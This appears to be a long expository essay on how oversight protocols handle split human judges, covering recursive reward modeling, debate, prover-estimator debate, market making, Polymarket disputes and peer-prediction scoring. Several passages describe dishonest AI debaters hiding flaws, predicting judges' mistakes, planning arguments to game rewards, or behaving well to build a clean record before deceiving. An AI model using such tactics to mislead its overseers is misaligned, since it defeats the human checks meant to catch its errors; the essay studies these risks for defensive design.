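A designer with one skilled person and six ordinary judges has to decide how to use the skilled one. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study a *two-level jury*, in which a chair does not vote but decides how much weight each voter gets. They assume that the chair judges voters by how often they would agree with the chair. A chair with skill p_c therefore estimates the skill of a voter with skill p_v as

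p_c p_v + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_v),

and uses the log-odds of that estimate as the weight.

The chair doesn't have to be very accurate. If five voters are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, their simple majority is right 82% of the time, and the best possible weights raise this to 90%. With a chair who is right only 60% of the time, the group reaches 89.8%. Any chair who is better than chance will rank the voters correctly, although one this weak greatly underestimates the differences between them.

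But taking a chair from the panel leaves one fewer voter. In simulations with seven people whose skills ranged evenly from 50% to 100%, a simple majority of all seven was right 92.9% of the time, while six voters with one chair were right 95.1% of the time. Adding a second chair reduced this to 93.7%. For other evenly spread ranges, setting one person aside usually lowered accuracy. If some people are worse than chance, one of them may become chair and give the worst voters the most weight. If everyone is highly skilled, losing a vote hurts accuracy more than better weighting helps it.

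Abramowitz and colleagues chose the chair at random and did not test a chair more skilled than the voters. Weighting votes can waste such a person's skill, as a simple calculation shows for the earlier panel of one specialist who is right 90% of the time and six independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

| What the specialist does | Cases the specialist judges | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
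| Sets weights for the other six | None | 68% |
| Casts one of seven equal votes | 100% | 79% |
| Decides when the six split 3–3 | 28% | 79% |
| Decides 3–3 and 4–2 splits | 73% | 89% |
| Decides every case alone | 100% | 90% |

The six voters are equally skilled, so a chair has no better or worse voters to tell apart. If the chair's vote counts the same as the others, it changes the result only when the six are tied, so a chair who votes only on ties gives the same accuracy with 28% of the work. Weighting is more useful when the voters differ a lot in skill and the designer doesn't know which ones are good.

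### More argument on the disputed point

The designer can also keep the same judges and give them more to consider. Suppose the four who approved the summary think that page 230 corrects page 212, and the three dissenters think it doesn't. The debaters could argue about that question alone before the panel votes again. If all seven then agree about page 230 but still split on the summary, they probably disagree about what "accurate" means or how much the omission matters, and further argument about the facts won't help.

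*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on disagreements between AI experts rather than between judges. The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI models gave different answers and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative condition, the models had up to five turns to look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer at any turn. A weaker AI judge then read the exchange and answered the question.

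Judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from both experts, and 49.2% after debate. Always trusting the more accurate expert in each pair would have made them right 64.6% of the time, but a judge would need to know which expert that was.

The judge contributed very little. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in a check with one judge model, the judge accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never caught it. With stronger judges, debate beat collaboration by about three points. Jiang and colleagues also left out questions that both experts initially got wrong, and they assumed the experts were honest. A dishonest expert could concede a true point, or persuade the other to abandon one, and the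 judge would see only a consensus.

This suggests that a protocol with a human panel could borrow the search for a crux but leave the decision to the judges. The AI debaters could agree on which question divides them and still argue opposite sides of it in front of the panel.

### The last level

Escalation has to end, and the last judges may also disagree, as can happen in a blockchain court that allows appeals. The final level therefore needs a rule that always produces an outcome, such as a majority vote by a panel with an odd number of judges, a decision by one named person, or a default in favour of the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. The designer could also apply Chow's rule and return no verdict, if somebody has already arranged what happens next.

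Cases that reach this level are harder than average, because the earlier judges have settled most of the easy ones. A specialist who is right about 90% of all summaries may be right about a much smaller share of those that divided seven people. The designer should measure the last judge's accuracy on escalated cases before relying on it.

If the judges disagree because their values differ, a more skilled judge is no more likely to be right. Sending the case from seven members of the public to a panel of engineers may resolve the split only because engineers weigh the risk to neighbours differently. Such a decision should go to someone with the authority to make it and the duty to answer for it, probably the regulator in the case of the plant. She should settle the final rule before anyone votes, because after seeing a 4–3 result she could choose whichever rule gives the verdict she prefers.

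## Splits inside recursive oversight

The panels described so far judged the whole summary at once. Recursive methods divide that judgment into smaller ones, so judges can disagree many times before anyone judges the summary as a whole. If a panel votes 4–3 that page 230 corrects page 212, the judge at the next level may see only "yes".

### How a small verdict becomes evidence for a larger one

In recursive reward modeling, a person judging difficult work relies on assistants trained on earlier human feedback. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one AI system runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second system helps a person judge the paper by checking whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately. If the people who trained the second system disagreed about what counts as a proper experiment, the person judging the paper will see that system's answer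 but not its trainers' disagreement.

Leike and colleagues add that the smaller questions must cover everything that matters, because training could push anything they leave out in an arbitrary direction. So judges can also disagree about which questions to include. Suppose an assistant replaces "Is the summary accurate?" with 27 questions, one about each chapter of the report, and none of them asks about omissions. All seven judges might agree on all 27 answers and still split 4–3 on whether the summary is accurate.

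In recursive debate, one debater divides a claim into subclaims, the opponent chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. With three subclaims at each of three levels, there are 27 possible final questions, but the judges answer only one, so a 4–3 vote on that question decides the whole debate.

### How errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow from one level to the next or a good design could dampen them. That depends partly on how each level uses the answers from below. Suppose one judge checks each of the 27 chapters, each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the protocol approves the summary only if every chapter passes. If the errors are independent, an accurate summary passes with probability 0.95²⁷, or about 25%.

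A majority of three independent judges is wrong about a chapter only 0.7% of the time, which raises the figure for the whole summary to 82%. But most of this gain disappears if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The third row below uses Yang and colleagues' model of correlated errors.

| Judges for each chapter | Judgments | Accurate summaries approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 | 25% |
| Three, independent errors | 81 | 82% |
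| Three, correlation of 0.3 | 81 | 39% |
| Three, identical errors | 81 | 25% |

Calling the third judge only when the first two differ would cut the 81 judgments to about 57 if the errors are independent.

Splits would be routine in such a tree. Three independent judges would disagree on 14% of the chapters, so 98% of accurate summaries would produce at least one split. The designer needs a rule that can be applied often and with little effort, because discussing every split at length would take more work than the original judging.

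Correlation between chapters has a different effect from correlation between judges. If a single misunderstanding makes the judges wrong about every chapter in 5% of summaries, and they make no other mistakes, the protocol approves 95% of accurate summaries. One wrong answer is enough to reject a summary, so errors on the other 26 chapters don't change the result.

These accumulated errors mainly cause false rejections. With one judge per chapter, a summary that misrepresents exactly one chapter would be accepted only 1.3% of the time, because acceptance requires missing that error and passing every other chapter. The regulator might accept this tradeoff. A developer collecting training labels probably wouldn't, since three quarters of the accurate summaries would get the wrong label.

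Error rates can also fall at each level up. If each claim needs only two of its three subclaims to hold, an error rate of 5% at the bottom falls to 0.7% one level up and 0.02% at the next. If each claim needs all three, the error rate rises to 14% and then 37%. The designer can't always choose the first rule, however. It suits three separate pieces of evidence for the same claim, but not a summary of three chapters, which is inaccurate if it gets one of them wrong.

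In a recursive debate the judge answers only one of the 27 questions, so an accurate summary loses only 5% of the time if the critic chooses that question at random. But a critic who can predict the judge's mistakes (a form of judge hacking) needs to find only one, and the judge would get at least one of the 27 questions wrong 75% of the time.

### Settling a split or passing a probability upward

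When a panel splits on a small question, it can report the majority answer, or it can report how likely each answer is and leave the next level to combine the probabilities. These two methods can lead to opposite verdicts.

Suppose a summary makes three statements and is accurate only if all of them are true. For each statement, seven independent judges who are right 60% of the time vote 4–3 that it is true. If each panel reports "true", the next level concludes that the summary is accurate. But each statement is only 60% likely to be true, so the chance that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22%.

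Majority votes can also make a claim look less likely than it is. Suppose the summary says that at least one of three safety tests succeeded, and the judges vote 4–3 that each test failed. Together, the three majority verdicts imply that the summary is wrong. But if each test independently has a 60% chance of having failed, the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

Both calculations assume that the three answers are unrelated. If all three statements depend on whether page 230 corrects page 212, they may be true or false together, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 60%. The panels would need to report how the answers depend on each other, for example how likely the second statement is if the first is true. They also shouldn't report their 57% vote share as a probability, because a 4–3 vote by independent judges is only as strong as evidence as one judge's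 verdict.

Settling a split where it arises is practical because the judges there have the relevant pages in front of them. A judge two levels up may not know what to do with 27 probabilities. The designer can combine the two methods by passing probabilities upward and sending back only the splits that could change the final verdict. If two statements are each 97% likely to be true and a third is 60% likely, the chance that all three are true is 56%, and settling the third would move it to 94% or zero. If one of the other statements is only 5% likely to be true, settling the third could raise the total from 3% to 5% at most, so that split isn't worth settling.

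### What early experiments measured

The first large test of recursive oversight with people used novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People compared its attempts at these smaller tasks, and their choices trained a reward model. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a whole book, and judging from the book itself would have cost over 50 times as much per comparison.

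The labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised. At higher levels that text consisted of other summaries, so labellers could end up accepting an earlier mistake as fact. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model saw only part of the chapter and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level would have had to treat the proposal as correct. Wu and colleagues think letting labellers consult the book might have reduced such errors. Ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings at any single step.

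For the final evaluation, two labellers read each of 40 new books and rated summaries of it. They agreed on which model-written summary was better nearly 80% of the time, but that figure only covers people who had read the book. Wu and colleagues report that labellers making judgments inside the tree agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Splits may therefore become more common higher up the tree, where earlier errors have accumulated and the judges can't check the source.

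*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement rates from a setting without recursion. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons between summaries, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion might therefore stop many splits from reaching the next level, although people who have discussed a comparison may also agree on a mistake.

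Later studies gave people written criticism of an AI system's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labellers read a passage, an AI system's answer to a question about it, and between 8 and 16 AI-written critiques of the answer. They marked which critiques were helpful, and sometimes which were clearly helpful rather than nit-picking. It is easier to judge whether a criticism is right than whether an answer is good, but judges who agree that a flaw exists can still disagree about whether it matters.

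In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to find mistakes in computer code. Evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", so a critic might be useful for rechecking small questions on which the judges agreed. But the critics sometimes invented bugs, and an invented bug could split a panel that had agreed on the right answer. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer.

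### Critiques of critiques

A judge can also evaluate criticism of the work instead of the work itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluation gets easier at each level of criticism. They gave 32 people multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of those answers, with the reasoning behind them, and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. A third group read two answers and two critiques before choosing an answer.

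The extra levels take more work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with majority votes that took about the same effort. One critique of critiques uses two answers, two critiques and a final judgment, or five pieces of work in total. The same effort could produce a majority vote among five direct answers, or among three critiques of the same two answers.

| Task | Critique of critiques | Majority of three critiques | Majority of five answers |
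|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.9% | 60.8% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 90.6% | 86.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Reasoning about figures | 79.7% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 85.9% | 84.9% | 83.6% |

The critique of critiques led the better of the two votes by between zero and four points. Each task had only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points, and differences this small could easily be chance. A third level of critique, which Wen and colleagues tested on two tasks, led the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 and 2.6 points. The critics were much more accurate than people who answered alone, which is good evidence that reading other people's reasoning helps, but there is little evidence that adding another level works better than a vote among critics.

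People also judged answers from an AI system that was better than they were at hard mathematics questions. They were right 44% of the time alone, and the system was right 63% of the time. People who read its answers reached 69%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70%. Adding a further level of critiques didn't help, as people who read it reached only 66%.

Wen and colleagues report how two small AI models did when the two answers or critiques they read disagreed, but not how people did. Both models were much weaker than today's, and they found the questions hard. When one earlier answer was right and the other wrong, the better model's critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer 1.1% of the time.

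None of these studies gave several people the same small question, settled their disagreements in different ways, and measured how that changed the final verdict. A developer could do this by planting an error in one chapter's summary, having three judges check every chapter, and combining the same votes once by majority and once as probabilities.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Recursive debate has a further difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many subclaims so that one of them must be wrong, but nobody can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A debater who insists that it is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and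 claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

In their alternative, *prover–estimator debate*, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true, given the answers to the earlier ones. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

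Suppose Alice makes 27 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can find it. Bob can assign each a 1 in 27 chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only about four percentage points. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent. If he says the main claim is 60% likely but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 25%, Alice earns a reward for saying 60% was too high. The possible rewards grow at each lower level, and the last round compares Bob's estimate with a human verdict instead of with his other estimates. If the verdict is "true" and Bob said 55%, Alice gains 0.45 for saying he was too low.

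A split panel would complicate this last step. If the seven judges voted 4–3 for "true", the majority verdict would still give Alice 0.45, although the judges were nearly as divided as Bob's estimate implied. Scoring Bob against the vote share of 4/7 would give Alice only 0.02. The theory assumes one definite human answer, so it doesn't settle which score is better.

### Why a true argument must be stable

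Letting Bob be unsure makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose all 27 of her subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one. Bob gives each a probability of 95%, which together imply that the conclusion is only 25% likely. He is wrong by 75 percentage points about the conclusion, but by only five about any subclaim that Alice could pursue. Bob can therefore defeat a true argument with small doubts, because they compound in the same way as small judging errors.

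Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. In the 2025 version, if the probability of each subclaim changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ε/2. With ε at 5%, that limit is 2.5 points, and Alice's argument from 27 subclaims far exceeds it. Instability can make the protocol reject good arguments, but an honest Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice on average, using not much more computation than she does.

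Majority voting can make an argument stable. For each question a person would have to answer, Alice finds several independent pieces of evidence and takes the answer that most of them support. With seven pieces behind each of the 27 subclaims, Bob's 5% doubt about each piece leaves only a 0.02% doubt about each subclaim. The conclusion then moves by about half a percentage point, well within the limit.

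The votes here come from pieces of evidence rather than judges, but they must be independent for the same reason. Each piece must be very likely to give the right answer whatever the other pieces show. If all seven passages rely on one measurement, the majority is wrong whenever that measurement is wrong. Safety also depends on independence, because the protocol replaces the original question with the question of which answer most of the evidence supports. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the protocol can't check for independence by asking more questions of the same kind, so somebody has to establish it by other means.

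A July 2026 revision of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem by redefining stability, and drops the majority-vote construction. The new definition allows the conclusion to move by up to K times ε, even if Bob's errors on different subclaims coincide. Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a conclusion, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, Bob must cast doubt on a quarter of the supporting studies at once. If his doubt about each is at most ε, he can do this with probability at most 4ε, so K is 4. But in a debate with d levels below the main claim, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/Kᵈ⁺¹ of the largest reward. With three such levels and K = 4, that is 1/256, which is a weak training signal.

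Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing that protocol. She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

### Evidence that only looks independent

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post online by August 2026, examines what happens to the majority-vote construction if the pieces of evidence aren't independent. In its example, a shared blind spot makes every piece wrong at once. Each piece still has the error rate that the protocol expects, so checking pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. But the majority is wrong as often as a single piece, however many pieces Alice supplies.

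Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the effective number of votes to 100. The post uses a standard inequality to bound how often the majority could be wrong, given only the error rate and the correlation. If each piece is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, a majority of a very large number of pieces could be wrong up to 2.3% of the time, whereas it would almost never be wrong if the errors were independent.

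The author says that the post formalises a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already named, and that no specialist has checked it. One step needs correcting, and the correction strengthens the objection. A blind spot that makes just over half the pieces fail can do more damage than one that makes every piece fail, which the post treats as the worst case. If each piece is wrong 5% of the time and all the pieces fail together, the majority is wrong in 5% of cases. If barely more than half fail each time, the majority could be wrong in nearly 10% of cases at the same error rate per piece.

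The July 2026 revision removed the construction that the post criticises. But its new definition of stability concerns Bob's estimates and still treats the final human judgment as correct. If a panel gives that judgment, its members can also share a blind spot.

As a partial defence, the post suggests measuring the correlation across many past debates and not relying on a majority when the bound is too high. It concedes that a dishonest debater could behave well until it had built up a clean record. For the summary, the designer could also ask Alice to name the original source of each piece of evidence, so that seven passages citing the same laboratory test would count as one.

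## Markets and payments that depend on divided judges

Prover–estimator debate scores the estimator's last estimate against a human verdict, so it is unclear what score the estimator should get when the judges split 4–3. Market-based oversight has this problem with every question, because it trains an AI system to predict people's final judgment.

### How market making trains a predictor

In the procedure from *AI safety via market making*, one model (the market) predicts what a judge will finally believe, and another (the adversary) writes arguments to move that prediction. Suppose the judge, after reading all the arguments, gives a probability of p\* that a summary is accurate. If pₜ is the market's prediction in round t, its loss for that round is

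−p\* log pₜ − (1 − p\*) log(1 − pₜ),

which is lowest when pₜ equals p\*. The adversary earns the distance between one prediction and the next, so an argument that moves the market from 0.8 to 0.4 earns 0.4, whether or not it is sound.

Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can influence the event being traded. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the judge says yes costs 80 cents. A trader who knows an argument that would cut the chance of a yes to 40% can buy "no" shares at 20 cents and then present the argument, which raises their value to 60 cents. If no argument could make the trader a profit, the price must already reflect all of them. The trained market should therefore immediately predict what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant.

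Both models must optimize only for the current round. An adversary that planned ahead could hold back its best argument and release facts in an order that pushed the price up and down, earning a reward each time.

One reader commented on the post that a judge who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong, and thought that debate could handle harder questions than market making. Suppose the models must convince a judge of the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can mention only two of them. In a debate, the opponent disputes one half of the list, then half of that, and reaches a single number in ten steps. Market making needs about a thousand arguments, because the judge has to add up the whole list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market's predictions for the two halves, leaving the judge one addition to check. The reader objected that the judge would then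 be relying on predictions they couldn't verify, and that for questions other than arithmetic, two predictions might each depend on the other.

Gho and colleagues tested the procedure without a human judge, so their results show only whether the exchange helps a model correct itself. Average accuracy for the Qwen family of models rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five tests. For the GPT and Llama families, the average change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of five. The two open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five tests. The researchers stopped the exchange once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other, so a market that moved from 0.45 to 0.60 would have counted as settled even though its answer had changed.

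### Whose belief settles the bet

If seven judges read the arguments, the designer has to decide what the market is predicting. It could be the share of judges who say yes, the majority's answer, or the answer of one judge chosen at random. Suppose a large pool of judges would split in a known proportion after reading everything, and the panel is a random sample of them. A contract that pays $1 for a yes, or a fraction of $1 equal to the share of yes votes, would have these values:

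| Judges in the pool who would say yes | Pays the share of yes votes | Pays on a majority of 7 | Pays on a majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The contract on one random judge has the same price as the contract on the share. The majority contracts are priced correctly for what they pay on, but they make the judges look more united than they are. A regulator who sees a price of 0.98 may not realise that two judges in five object to the summary.

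The settlement rule also affects which arguments the adversary looks for. An argument that cuts support from 60% to 50% moves the price by 0.10 if the market settles on the share of judges in support, and by 0.21 if it settles on the majority vote of seven judges. An argument that cuts support from 90% to 80% still moves the first price by 0.10, but the second by only 0.03. A developer who settles the market on the majority vote therefore gives the adversary little reason to mention page 212 if it would trouble only one judge in ten.

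A share price of $0.60 could mean that 60% of judges will say yes, or that there is a 60% chance that they will all say yes and a 40% chance that they will all say no. The designer can distinguish these cases with a second contract that pays $1 if two randomly chosen judges disagree. It is worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = $0.48 in the first case and nothing in the second. If its price stays high after the adversary has run out of arguments, the judges probably differ about values or the meaning of the question.

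### How Polymarket settles disputed bets

Real prediction markets also have to settle bets when people disagree about what happened. Polymarket, where people bet on public events, relies on a blockchain protocol called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, which was $750 in a case from March 2025. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, usually two hours to two days, it becomes final. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals.

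A first challenge normally cancels the proposal and reopens the question. After a second, UMA token holders vote, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens behind it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), they submit sealed votes and reveal them later, the vote takes two to four days, and "incorrect" voters lose some of their tokens. A vote is incorrect if it is for the losing side, because the protocol has no other answer to check it against.

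The best-known dispute arose in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that the market drew more than $200 million in trades. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others disagreed because it lacked a tie or a matching set. Users proposed and challenged both answers, and the token holders finally chose "no". Traders who had bet on "yes" accused UMA of bias and centralised control, while its co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

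Everyone could see the photographs, so the disagreement was about the meaning of "suit". Other large disputes were also about the wording of the question. One, reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026), was about whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. In another, traders disagreed about whether the company Strategy's bitcoin sale counted as a sale "by May 31", because the company sold in the last days of May 2026 but announced it on 1 June. Polymarket told voters that a confirmation after the deadline did not count.

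Some complaints are about who controls the vote rather than ambiguity. CoinDesk (2025) describes a market on a mineral deal with Ukraine that settled as "yes" although the governments had announced no agreement. Many users suspected that one large token holder had decided the vote. Polymarket called the result unexpected but refused refunds. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (July 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

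UMA has since introduced a version of its system that can restrict who proposes answers, by default to an approved list. This may prevent careless proposals, but token holders still vote on disputes. Polymarket also clarifies questions after they open. Nechepurenko matched clarifications with requests for an answer, and in 83% of the 1,711 pairs the clarification came after the request but before anyone proposed an answer. Clarifying a question is a good response to ambiguity, but it can be unfair to people who have already bet. A developer training an AI market can discard the earlier predictions and start again.

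Wen, Zhou and Huang also asked AI models to decide 259 of the disputes, using only information from before the vote. The best model matched UMA's result 89.6% of the time. This measures how well the model predicted the vote, not whether the vote was right, and the models may have found market prices or commentary that pointed to the likely winner. The models could hardly tell from a question's rules whether it would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

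### Do jurors vote for what they expect others to say?

A successful Polymarket trader quoted in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* says that UMA's penalties encourage people to vote with the perceived majority instead of following the facts. In theory, the trader is right. Suppose a judge has found page 212 and is 80% sure that the summary is inaccurate, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will approve it. If she wins a token for matching the majority and loses one for not matching it, she gains 0.4 tokens on average by approving and loses 0.4 by rejecting. Sealed ballots don't remove this incentive, because she only has to guess how the others will vote.

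*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a simpler example. Two players see a picture and earn points if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Payment for matching works when the answer is obvious to everyone, but it discourages people from reporting what only they know.

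Kleros, another blockchain court, weakens this incentive by allowing appeals. It draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, and jurors on the losing side lose tokens to those on the winning side. Each appeal goes to a panel with twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, so a case that starts with three jurors can go to seven, then fifteen. The final verdict determines the payments in every round. In the earlier example, suppose the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that an appeal panel would read page 212 and reject the summary. Voting honestly then earns her more on average if she thinks the chance of an appeal is above 40%. If she expects the larger panel to miss the page too, appeals give her no reason to vote honestly.

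This shows what the payments encourage, but not how many jurors act on it. The best experimental evidence in Lehmann's review gives some reason for optimism. Ezra Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment rules for ten forecasting tasks. Those paid for matching the predictions of a group of proven forecasters were significantly more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy. But the participants knew the group was skilled, so their best strategy may have been to look for the truth. Jurors who must match other ordinary jurors have less reason to look for it.

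### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* pays a judge for information that helps to predict another judge's answer. The version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use for AI models pays

log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

The judge earns more when the other judge's answer was unlikely in general but likely given hers. Suppose 90% of all verdicts are "accurate", but when one judge says "not accurate", there is a 40% chance that another will agree. A judge who has found an error has these choices:

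| Her report | Chance of matching the other judge | Average peer-prediction payment (base-2 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Not accurate (honest) | 40% | 0.45 |
| Accurate | 60% | −0.20 |

A judge whose honest report is "not accurate" would lie if the designer paid her just for matching another judge's report. Peer prediction makes honesty the better choice because it pays 2 for a match on "not accurate", which is rare, and only about 0.05 for a match on "accurate".

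However, the judges could agree to approve everything without reading it. In this example, each would earn 0.052 per summary, compared with 0.054 for honest work. If the designer recalculates the probabilities from the panel's own verdicts on many summaries, a panel that always approves will earn nothing, because one judge's verdict no longer helps to predict another's. The judges could still coordinate on something easy to see, such as the summary's length.

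### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks each judge for a verdict and a prediction of how the others will answer. The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write it, a judge who gives answer k scores

log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + Σ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ), summed over every possible answer j.

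Here x̄ₖ is the share of judges who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this judge's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted. The second penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one. (Prelec's general version can give the second term a different weight.)

Suppose the four judges who approve the summary predict that 78% of judges will approve it, and the three dissenters predict 66%. Only 57% approve it, so "not accurate" is more common than the judges predicted. With natural logarithms, each dissenter scores 0.46 and each approver scores −0.35. A dissenter who expects to lose the vote can still expect a good score.

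Under the Bayesian truth serum, no judge in a very large group with shared background beliefs can gain by lying if the others are honest. That result doesn't cover a panel of seven, but researchers have designed variants for small groups. The serum pays for honest reports whether or not the question has a right answer, so a designer could also use it when judges differ in values, though it doesn't determine which side should win.

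### When the minority is surprisingly popular

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to choose an answer. Their *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted. Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, so the rule selects it even if most people answer "yes".

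The same can happen on the panel. Suppose the error on page 212 is easy to miss, so that 90% of judges approve a summary when it is accurate and 60% approve it when it isn't. The judges know these rates, and before reading they think both cases are equally likely. A judge who approves the summary then thinks it is 60% likely to be accurate, and predicts an approval rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. A judge who found the error thinks it is 20% likely to be accurate and predicts 66%. These predictions, which match those in the previous example, average 73%. Only 57% of the judges approved, so the rule returns "not accurate", in agreement with the three dissenters.

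The rule works because each judge's prediction is a mixture of 90% and 60%, and so lies between them. If the summary is inaccurate, the approval rate in a large pool will be 60%, which is below every prediction. If the summary is accurate, the rate will be 90%, above every prediction. With only seven judges, chance matters more:

| Rule for seven judges | Accurate summaries approved | Inaccurate summaries rejected |
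|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.7% | 29% |
| Surprisingly popular | 85% | 84% |

In this example, the surprisingly popular rule rejects any summary with at least two dissenters. A designer who knew both approval rates would choose the same threshold. The rule lets the designer learn the threshold from the judges' predictions instead, but the judges have to know how often their colleagues miss such errors.

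People often overestimate how many others share their view. If the four approvers predicted 70% approval and the three dissenters predicted 30%, the average prediction would be 53%. Actual approval would be 57%, so approval would be surprisingly popular and the rule would return the wrong answer. The rule is also unsuitable for disagreements about values. If more judges than expected care about the risk to neighbours, the panel has misjudged its members' values, but this doesn't make the minority right.

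### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later participant's prediction in place of the truth. Judges arrive one at a time, see every earlier prediction and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If r is the last prediction, a judge who moves the market from q to q′ earns

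r log(q′/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − q′)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the market prediction is 0.8 that the summary is accurate. A judge reads page 212 and reports 0.3, and the last judge reports 0.2. The judge who read the page earns 0.81, using natural logarithms. Another judge who had raised the prediction from 0.3 to 0.6 would lose 0.31. Repeating the previous prediction earns nothing, so a panel that never reads the report earns nothing from this formula.

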